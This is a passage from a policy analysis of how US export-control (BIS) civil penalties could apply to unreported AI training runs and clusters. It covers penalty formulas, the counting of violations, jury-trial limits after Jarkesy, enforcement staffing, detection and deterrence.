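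Basing the penalty for an unreported training run on the chip purchase is hard to defend. The developer may have bought the chips years earlier and will use them for many other purposes, including answering customers' questions. The run took up 104 days of the cluster's life. If the developer hid three runs on the same cluster, BIS could count the same purchase three times.

The purchase is a much better fit for an unreported cluster. When a developer buys a cluster large enough to require a report and doesn't file one, the purchase is the event it should have reported, and the seller's invoice gives a price. The existing wording works better here than in any other domestic case. Even so, a developer that assembled its cluster from hundreds of orders could argue about which of them was the transaction, and one that designed its own chips might have no comparable invoice.

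BIS could threaten a developer with a $6 billion fine for not reporting its cluster but only a $374,474 fine for not reporting a training run there, even though the training is what might produce a dangerous model.

### The economic benefit of not reporting

BIS's other fallback is the economic benefit of the transaction. For a missing report, the most direct benefit is the work the developer avoided. BIS's burden estimate implies about 83 hours per quarterly report if 15 companies had to file. At $500 an hour for lawyers and engineers, each report would cost about $42,000. Twice that is well below the fixed cap, so the maximum for the four reports stays at $1.5 million.

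The developer may have had more valuable reasons to hide the run. It might have feared that a leak would help a competitor, or that officials would press it to delay the model's release. If avoiding a month's delay earned it an extra $100 million, doubling that benefit would give $200 million. But BIS would have to prove what would have happened if the developer had reported the run, and the 2024 proposal gave BIS no power to delay a release.

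BIS could also cite all of the developer's earnings from the finished model as a benefit, but those earnings come from training and selling the model, which were lawful. Without a transaction, BIS could not count either kind of benefit.

The table shows the maximum fine under each approach, with the $3 billion cluster and the $500 hourly rate as assumptions.

| What BIS treats as the transaction value | Value | Maximum for one violation | Maximum for four |
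|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $374,474 | $1.5 million |
| Computing contract | $500 million | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Purchase of the cluster | $3 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| Cost of preparing a report | $42,000 | $374,474 | $1.5 million |
| Profit from avoiding a month's delay | $100 million | $200 million | $800 million |

The last two columns are far apart because section 4819 allows a fine "for each violation". A developer would object strongly to being fined four times over one contract or one month's profit. BIS's own practice supports that objection, since in an early settlement it generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. The more BIS relies on the contract as the transaction, the harder it is to justify four charges.

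### How many violations

Congress did not define the unit of violation in section 4819. If no transaction has a value, the count alone determines the maximum.

| What BIS counts | Violations | Combined maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden run, once | 1 | $374,474 |
| Each missing report | 4 | $1.5 million |
| The run and the cluster, in each missing report | 8 | $3.0 million |
| Each false answer, if the developer files but lies five times a quarter | 20 | $7.5 million |
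| Each day that each report is late, one year after the first deadline | 911 | $341 million |

Counting missing reports fits the text best, because each quarterly deadline would be a separate reporting requirement under paragraph (H). The developer could argue that it made a single decision to hide the run. BIS does consider whether violations stem from the same error or omission, but a company that reconsiders every quarter whether to report, and each time chooses not to, has made more than one decision.

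The boycott settlements, such as Quantum's, support counting each item omitted from a report as a violation. They give less guidance on whether to count the same item again when later reports omit it, because a company reports each boycott request only once, whereas the hypothetical run belonged in four successive reports. BIS could cite the settlements for counting one violation per run or one per run for each report that omitted it.

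If the developer filed its notices but lied in its answers, the number of violations would depend partly on how many questions BIS asked. The 2024 proposal listed the topics but left BIS to write the questions. Ten detailed questions about security might produce ten false statements, while a single question might produce only one.

The proposal's follow-up reports could also, perversely, expose a developer that disclosed its run to more violations than one that hid it. A developer that filed an honest notice but then forgot the seven quarterly confirmations that it had nothing more to report could face seven violations and a maximum penalty of $2.6 million. One that never filed a notice could face four violations, because the duty to send confirmations began only with a notice.

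Counting each day as a separate violation would raise the maximum penalty substantially, but section 4819 does not do this, so Congress would have to add that rule. Without it, BIS would need to find 2,671 violations to bring the maximum to $1 billion, more than it could plausibly find in one run.

### Writing a penalty for compute reports

Congress could avoid most of these disputes by specifying how to calculate the fine. A good penalty has to work when a developer makes an honest mistake about the threshold, when a developer knowingly hides a run, and when a developer owns its chips and has no contract to value.

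The honest mistake could come from the proposal's unclear definition of a run. Suppose the developer trained its model in four stages of 9 × 10^25 operations each and treated them as separate runs, all below the threshold. If BIS later decided that they were one run, the developer would have unintentionally missed four reports.

| Penalty, with illustrative rates | Maximum for an honest mistake | Maximum for a knowing omission |
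|---|---|---|
| Twice the market price of the computing, once per run | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 percent of annual revenue | $680 million at Anthropic's recent rate | The same |
| $34 million per missing report | $136 million | $136 million |
| Tiers based on knowledge | $1.5 million, or nothing if corrected promptly | $1 billion |

Congress could stay closest to the present formula by defining the transaction value as the market price of the computing used in the run, whether the developer rented or owned the chips. BIS would publish an average hourly price for each main type of chip and multiply it by the hours used. All developers would then face the same maximum penalty for the same run, whatever prices they had negotiated with their suppliers. Epoch reached $490 million for Grok 4 from both rental prices and the cost of ownership, which suggests that this approach could give sensible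 figures for owned chips.

BIS would need records of chip use to apply the formula, and a developer hiding a run might not have kept them. Congress could let BIS presume that the whole cluster was used for the run unless the developer showed otherwise. The law should also state that the value counts once per run, or the $1 billion maximum could become $4 billion. For an honest mistake, the current guidelines would set the base penalty at up to $500 million, or up to $250 million if the developer disclosed the mistake. BIS could choose a much lower figure but would not have to.

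A share of revenue is easier to find, because large companies publish audited accounts, and it doesn't matter who owns the chips. But revenue may have little to do with the cost of the run. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would face a maximum of $500,000 at 1 percent, even if it spent $500 million of its investors' money on training. A conglomerate would pay a share of its revenue from unrelated businesses. The choice of year also matters a great deal in this industry. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so 1 percent of its annual rate was $56 million. A year later, 1 percent was $680 million.

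A higher fixed cap is the simplest change, and it also treats renters and owners alike. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise the cap to $1.2 million, so the maximum for four missing reports would be $4.8 million, still less than 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Matching Seagate's 27 percent would require a cap of about $34 million per report. Congress would have to limit a cap of that size to compute reports, since an exporter that mistyped a customs filing would otherwise face it too. BIS would also have to change its guidelines, or the base penalty in a non-egregious case would still be zero.

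Penalty tiers for late, missing and false reports could separate honest mistakes from hidden runs, but it would be better for Congress to base the tiers on what the developer knew. If the maximum were lower for a missing report than for a false one, a developer hiding a run would have a reason to file nothing. A developer that filed late or misread the threshold would pay nothing if it corrected the problem within, say, 30 days of finding it, and otherwise no more than the existing fixed cap. A developer that knowingly withheld a report or lied in it would face a fine based on the market price of the computing.

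BIS would then have to prove knowledge to reach the higher tier, which it does not have to do for an ordinary civil fine. Its 2024 proposal included the EAR's definition of "knowledge" but did not use the term in the reporting duty, so a drafter could use that definition here. The extra burden seems reasonable when the maximum rises from $1.5 million to $1 billion. Combining tiers with a proxy for value is the only one of the four designs that deals adequately with all three situations.

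### Whether large fines for missing reports are disproportionate

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use BIS's penalties as a model for AI reporting. The 2024 rule would not have created its own fine, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a separate daily penalty. Both the comparison with export fines and the arguments for and against it are therefore inferences from how those fines work.

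A developer could object that $1 billion is an absurd penalty for four missing emails, since the run was lawful and no forbidden customer received anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts in its guidelines that many violations come from good-faith misreadings or carelessness and often deserve no more than a warning letter. It also promises a response proportionate to the nature of the violation. The guidelines treat it as a mitigating factor if BIS would have licensed an export anyway. Similarly, if BIS had no power to stop the run, the developer could argue that a truthful report would have changed nothing.

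One counterargument is that the report itself is the safeguard. When it announced the proposal, BIS called the information "vital" for ensuring that AI systems are safe and reliable. An illegal shipment can be discovered at a port, through a supplier or in a customer's factory, but a domestic training run crosses no border. Without the first notice, BIS would not know to ask whether the developer's tests had found dangerous capabilities. One stated purpose of the proposal was to help the government decide whether to invest in countering such capabilities. If a developer hid a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the government could lose months of preparation.

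This convincingly answers the claim that a missing report is mere paperwork, but it does not show that the fine should rise with the cost of computing. The harm depends on what the model can do and how long the government remains unaware of it, and a cheaper run may produce a more dangerous model. However, officials can estimate the computing cost soon after they discover a run, while establishing the danger may take much longer. The reporting threshold already relies on the same rough link between computing and capability.

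Deterrence is a better reason for a large maximum. If a developer thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, a $1.5 million fine makes hiding the run a bad bet only when the developer expects to gain less than about $150,000 from it. A $1 billion fine does the same for gains of up to $100 million, which is closer to what a developer might expect from beating a competitor to market. This reasoning does not apply to a developer that honestly thought its run was below the threshold, because that developer never weighed the fine against the gain from hiding it.

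## Limits of the model: courts, staff and bargaining

A $1 billion maximum fine can deter a developer only if BIS may lawfully impose it and has a reasonable chance of discovering a hidden training run. Both conditions are in doubt, because the Supreme Court has begun to limit the fines agencies can impose without a jury, and BIS's investigators already have more leads than they can follow.

### Fines without a jury

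The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", broadly the claims that courts of law, rather than courts of equity, traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right applies when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks a fine for securities fraud, so the SEC can no longer impose such fines through its own hearings.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the jury right applied because a fine meant to punish is a typical remedy of the law courts and securities fraud closely resembles the common-law claim of fraud. The Court also considered the exception for "public rights", under which Congress may let an agency decide certain disputes, but held that it did not cover securities fraud. The Court has never fully defined this exception,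 though it has long covered subjects including immigration, tax collection and foreign commerce.

BIS also fines companies after an in-house hearing with no jury. The law firm Miller & Chevalier warned that *Jarkesy* could limit penalties for both export-control and sanctions violations.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld another agency's fines, but for a reason that doesn't help BIS. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), eight of the nine justices agreed that these fines were constitutional because nobody has to pay one until the government wins its case at a new trial. If a company ignores the FCC's order, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove its case to a jury as if the FCC had found nothing. In the meantime the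 company owes no interest, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it.

BIS's fines have none of these features. The Under Secretary's decision is binding, and a company that challenges it in court does not get a new trial before a jury. BIS has also attached consequences to non-payment in its settlements, including interest for Seagate and a threatened one-year loss of export privileges for Bosch. The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026) points out that few statutes resemble the FCC's. If a company refused to settle and demanded a jury, BIS would have to rely on the public-rights exception.

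### Whether the exception covers export fines

Foreign commerce is on the Court's list, which helps BIS. The Department of Justice (2026) described the history in a brief defending fines under a visa programme for farm workers. In 1818 Congress let customs appraisers penalise importers who undervalued their goods, and the Supreme Court repeatedly upheld such penalties. In 1909 the Court said that no individual has a vested right to engage in foreign commerce. The department also argued that bringing goods or workers into the country is a privilege, and that Congress can require anyone who accepts a privilege to accept agency fines for breaking its conditions. BIS could make the same argument about a company that exports under a licence.

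An exporter could reply that these examples concern goods and people entering the country, and ask for an equally long history of agency fines on exports. In *Jarkesy*, the Court warned that the exception has no basis in the Constitution's text and that judges should apply it with care.

Appeals courts have disagreed about how to apply it. None of the cases that the Congressional Research Service reviewed involved export controls.

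| Case | Appeals court | Subject | Could the agency decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axalta | Third Circuit | Shipping hazardous materials by air | Yes |
| Sligo Creek | Fourth Circuit | Health and safety in nursing homes | Yes |
| Ortega | Fifth Circuit | Misconduct by bank officers | Yes |
| Bonan | Seventh Circuit | Misconduct by a bank director | Yes |
| Sun Valley | Third Circuit | Treatment of foreign farm workers | No |
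| Texas Tobacco Barn | Fifth Circuit | Selling unauthorised vapes | No |
| Intuit | Fifth Circuit | Deceptive advertising | No |

Some of these courts asked whether Congress had created a new duty or merely repackaged a claim that common-law courts already recognised. They relied on *Atlas Roofing*, in which the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. The Court later compared those rules to a detailed building code. BIS would have a strong case under this test. The export rules are highly technical, and a company can break them without injuring anyone, which the Fourth Circuit counted in favour of agency fines.

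The Fifth Circuit was stricter in the vape case. It compared the seller's conduct to the old wrong of selling "bad provisions or wine" and faulted the government for not showing that such matters had historically been outside the courts' control. Under that test, BIS would need its own historical evidence on export penalties.

IPWatchdog's *The Jarkesy Question* (2025) considers a similar challenge to the International Trade Commission, which also imposes large fines in-house. It finds the parallel with *Jarkesy* compelling at first sight, but calls the public-rights doctrine a powerful counterargument. That is also a fair assessment of BIS's fines for unlicensed exports. BIS's position is weaker when it fines a company for lying, because a false statement is closer to fraud, the claim at issue in *Jarkesy*. BIS could answer that common-law fraud required a victim who believed the lie and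 lost something as a result, whereas an exporter who lies breaks the rule even if nobody is fooled.

The Supreme Court may soon clarify the exception. On 10 November 2026 it heard the government's appeal in Sun Valley, a case in which the Labor Department had ordered a New Jersey farm to pay $211,800 in penalties and about $345,000 in back wages. NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reported that the justices seemed divided. If they accept the argument about privileges, BIS's position will be stronger. If they rule for the farm only because its obligations resembled an employment contract, little will change for BIS. If they narrow the exception more broadly, BIS's fines will be at risk.

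### Why domestic reporting is more vulnerable

A developer that trains a model in Texas on its own chips is not engaging in foreign commerce and needs no export licence, so the government could not use its two best historical arguments for letting BIS impose the fine.

The government could still argue from *Atlas Roofing*. No common-law court heard claims about unreported training runs, and a reporting duty that depends on the number of operations looks much more like a building code than fraud. Agency fines for missing reports also have some precedent. The Department of Justice's brief mentions early twentieth-century laws that let officials fine shipping companies for failing to provide lists of the foreigners on board. But those ships were bringing people into the country, so the precedent supports requiring reports on foreign cloud customers better than it supports requiring reports on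 domestic training.

The government could win under the Third and Fourth Circuits' approach but lose under the Fifth Circuit's. A developer with a data centre in Texas might be able to bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit. A smaller fine would not avoid the problem, because the Seventh Amendment applies to claims worth more than $20.

Making the report a condition of an export licence would help with developers that export chips, because they would have accepted the duty to report in return for permission to export.

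If BIS lost its power to fine, it might not be able to sue for penalties instead. A general statute lets the government sue for a penalty when Congress has not specified how to enforce it, but ECRA specifies that the Commerce Department imposes the fine. In its Sun Valley brief, the government left open whether the general statute would apply after a court struck down an agency's power to fine.

BIS could still refer wilful violations to prosecutors, and it would probably keep its power to issue denial orders, since *Jarkesy* concerned fines. But in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit extended *Jarkesy*'s reasoning to an order that stopped the software company Intuit from advertising products as free. A company could cite that decision against a denial order. BIS would reply that a denial order withdraws access to foreign trade, over which the government has much more control than over advertising.

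### Designing a fine that survives

Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by copying the FCC's system. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) sets out what that would involve: no interest or penalty for refusing to pay before trial, no use of the unpaid fine against the company in other matters, and a full trial before the government can collect. BIS would lose some leverage, because it could no longer threaten a company's export privileges for refusing to pay before trial. It would also depend on the Justice Department, which could decline to sue.

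Another option, which seems better suited to compute reports, is to let the company choose between BIS's hearing and a federal court. A developer facing a $374,474 fine would often accept the agency's hearing because a trial might cost more than the fine, while one facing $1 billion could insist on a jury. Congress could also let BIS sue without the Justice Department.

A jury trial would make large cases slower and might expose sensitive details about a model. But the head of BIS would no longer have the final say on charges brought by BIS, which is a substantial benefit when the maximum fine is $1 billion.

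ECRA also limits how far courts can check BIS's other decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most functions under ECRA from the general law on agency rulemaking and court review. Penalty hearings are an exception, but it is less clear whether this also guarantees ordinary court review of the resulting fine. The National Academies noted that ECRA's 1979 predecessor was the only major export-control statute exempt from that kind of review.

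The exemption would make it hard for a developer to argue that BIS had defined a "training run" unreasonably, although a constitutional claim could probably still go ahead. If Congress extends ECRA to compute reports, it should allow ordinary court review. The usual defence of such exemptions, that export controls involve urgent judgements about foreign policy, is weaker for a quarterly report on work inside the United States.

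### What the penalty totals measure

BIS's penalties rose about twentyfold between 2024 and 2025, according to rounded figures in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

| Calendar year | Civil fines | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

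Two-thirds of the 2025 total came from criminal cases, which the Justice Department prosecutes and courts decide. A handful of cases also account for most of the money. BIS itemises them only for the fiscal year, which ended in September 2025:

- Cadence accounted for $95.3 million of the $108.1 million in civil fines, or 88 percent.
- Cadence also accounted for $78.5 million of the $84.0 million in criminal fines, or 93 percent.
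- One man accounted for $70.2 million of the $81.5 million in forfeitures, or 86 percent. His convictions were for offences such as aircraft fraud, money laundering and employing uncertified mechanics, and none was for an export violation.

Without Cadence, civil fines for the fiscal year would have been $12.8 million, not much more than BIS imposed in calendar 2024. The total still depends on single large cases. *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* (Torres, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that civil penalties had already doubled from the previous year. The Applied Materials fine alone was more than twice the 2025 total.

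BIS can impose very large penalties, but it rarely does. It counted 53 administrative actions in fiscal 2025, and only ten were fines, with a median of about $1.1 million. Of the rest, 29 denied export privileges to people already convicted of crimes, 13 concerned temporary denial orders, and one was the M&M Wireless settlement, which involved no fine.

BIS also uses these totals to argue that enforcement pays for itself. Peters told Congress that his office received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. The $278 million includes the suspended half of Cadence's civil fine. Without Cadence and the aircraft case, the total would have been about $35 million, well below the office's budget. The purpose of enforcement is to prevent dangerous exports, so the money could be well spent even if fines didn't cover it. But if the budget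 depended on large fines, it would be unreliable, and BIS might be tempted to pursue profitable cases over important ones.

### Staff and money

Officials say BIS has too few investigators. Peters described its resources as "spread thin", and Kessler told Congress that investigators faced more cases and leads than they could handle. Both were asking for more money, so they had reason to emphasise the shortage, but the agency's workload supports their claim. BIS handles about 30,500 licence applications a year, and its enforcement staff investigate smuggling networks that span several countries.

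The president's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed raising enforcement funding by 123 percent, to about $194 million. Congress provided a smaller increase. The fiscal 2027 request would raise funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions. The $122 million base is about 40 percent more than in 2025, if both figures cover the same spending. The stopgap budget law that runs until 11 December 2026 has probably delayed any increase, since stopgaps usually keep agencies near their previous funding.

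Compute reporting would add relatively little routine work, because BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds at first. However, BIS would need staff who can judge whether a developer has counted its operations correctly or split one run into two. Kessler's request included money for specialised engineers, but for the half of BIS that reviews licences, not for the investigators.

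### Finding an unreported run

BIS's main detection methods involve shipped goods. In fiscal 2025 it detained 705 shipments, seized 232 and carried out 1,840 checks on foreign recipients of American goods. A domestic training run involves no shipment to stop or foreign customer to visit.

The clusters are hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100 chips draws well over 100 megawatts, and utilities, builders and chip suppliers would all know about it. BIS could compare their records with the developers' reports if Congress gave it access to those records. But the records would not show whether a developer was training a new model or running a finished one for customers, since either can keep a cluster busy for months.

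Releasing a model makes its training run easier to discover, because outside researchers can try to estimate the computing it used, as Epoch AI did for Grok 4. A model used only inside the company would be much harder to find, and it could be the one the government most needs to know about, since nobody outside would have tested it.

In such a case BIS would probably depend on an employee coming forward. Rewards and legal protection for employees who do so might therefore improve detection more than hiring more BIS staff would. BIS could also require developers to keep logs of chip use, and could inspect a random sample of those logs, so that a developer would risk discovery even if no employee came forward.

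A large developer could afford a $1.5 million fine even if it was certain to be caught, so more detection would not make up for a maximum that low. If the maximum were $1 billion and BIS imposed it, raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 20 percent would add $100 million to the expected fine.

### Whether large fines change behaviour

BIS's leaders believe small fines failed. Kessler told Congress that too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", but that this had "changed dramatically" under the current administration. Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told Kharon (2026) that the Applied Materials fine may reflect a perception that big companies ignore small penalties. He noted that BIS chose to mention the company's revenue in the settlement.

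These are opinions about deterrence, and the rise in penalties does not confirm them. Penalties can rise because BIS catches more violators, because it fines each one more, or because companies break the rules more often. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many companies break the rules, including those BIS never catches. BIS could estimate this by checking a random sample of shipments each year. Its annual report gives the number of foreign checks, but not how many found a violation.

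The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Seagate's fine did not stop Bosch's sensor subsidiary, but the supplier that warned the subsidiary may have been more careful about Huawei because of the fine.

AI developers might respond to penalties more consistently than exporters do. A rule that has a clear numerical threshold and applies to about 15 companies, all with lawyers, leaves less room for ignorance than rules that affect thousands of exporters. A large fine should therefore be a reasonably good deterrent for a developer that weighs the risks.

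### Settling years later

BIS settles its large cases years after the violations begin. Seagate settled two years and eight months after its first illegal sale, Applied Materials almost five years after its first shipment through Korea, and Bosch nearly six years after its first violation. Cadence settled about ten years after its exports to the military university began.

A fine deters somewhat less when it comes years later. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a $1 billion fine in five years' time costs a developer the equivalent of $784 million today, which is still a powerful deterrent. A more serious problem with the delay, which no fine could make up for, is that the government could learn about a dangerous model only after the developer had used it and perhaps replaced it several times.

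In BIS's defence, these cases involved hundreds of transactions, records in several countries and, for Cadence, a parallel criminal investigation. Proving that a developer missed a report should be simpler once BIS knows about the training run. BIS can also quickly issue a temporary denial order when it fears further violations. But only two of its 13 actions on such orders in fiscal 2025 were new orders, and most of the rest renewed bans on Russian airlines.

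Settlements also vary widely. In November 2024 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 over about $17.1 million of exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List, or 3 percent of their value. Nine months later Cadence's civil fine was 210 percent of the value of its exports. The cases differed in important ways, and BIS needs some freedom to reward cooperation. But a developer's lawyers could reasonably expect to negotiate a very large maximum penalty down, especially if the company could threaten to demand a jury trial.

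Another fiscal 2025 settlement suggests that BIS does not always use the highest available value. Hallewell Ventures paid $374,474, exactly the fixed cap, for flying a Bombardier Global 7500 from the Maldives to Russia without a licence. The business jet costs tens of millions of dollars new. BIS's short summary doesn't explain the fine, but BIS may have treated the flight as a violation with no transaction value. A developer could cite this case if BIS tried to base a fine for an unreported run on the price of the chips.

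Developers would also have the kind of political leverage that helped ZTE get its ban lifted. An administration that wanted American companies to lead in AI might hesitate to enforce a severe penalty against one of them. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a minimum fine for knowingly hiding a run, or by requiring BIS to explain publicly why it had settled for less.

### Full answers or lawyers' answers

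Heavy penalties could make developers less candid. Suppose a developer's engineers find that a model gave partial help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in three of 50 tests, and they aren't sure how much it matters. They might describe the tests in detail and explain their doubts. A lawyer worried about a fine for each false statement might cut this to a statement that no result exceeded the company's safety threshold. Both answers could be true, but BIS would learn far less from the second and could not fine the developer for it unless it was misleading.

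BIS's defenders can reasonably cite its record in reply. In fiscal 2025 the agency sent 455 warning letters and imposed ten fines, so most companies it contacts about possible violations have little reason to fear a large penalty. Significant disclosures also rose after BIS began penalising companies for staying silent. If a company gave a vague answer, BIS could ask for the test results themselves.

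However, a company that discloses an illegal shipment is admitting a past violation, usually in a document its lawyers prepared, in the hope of a smaller fine. This is quite different from engineers volunteering their uncertainty about a new model. The rise in disclosures is good evidence that the threat of a fine can make companies admit violations, but we can infer little from it about whether they would speak freely about risks.

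The right penalty may depend on what BIS asks. BIS can check a training run's dates, location and chip-hours against other records, and a developer has no good reason to be vague about them. Large fines make sense for concealing or falsifying those facts. Congress could protect good-faith opinions about what a model might be able to do, even if they later proved wrong, and punish only deliberate deception. Engineers could then describe their doubts without exposing the company to a fine.
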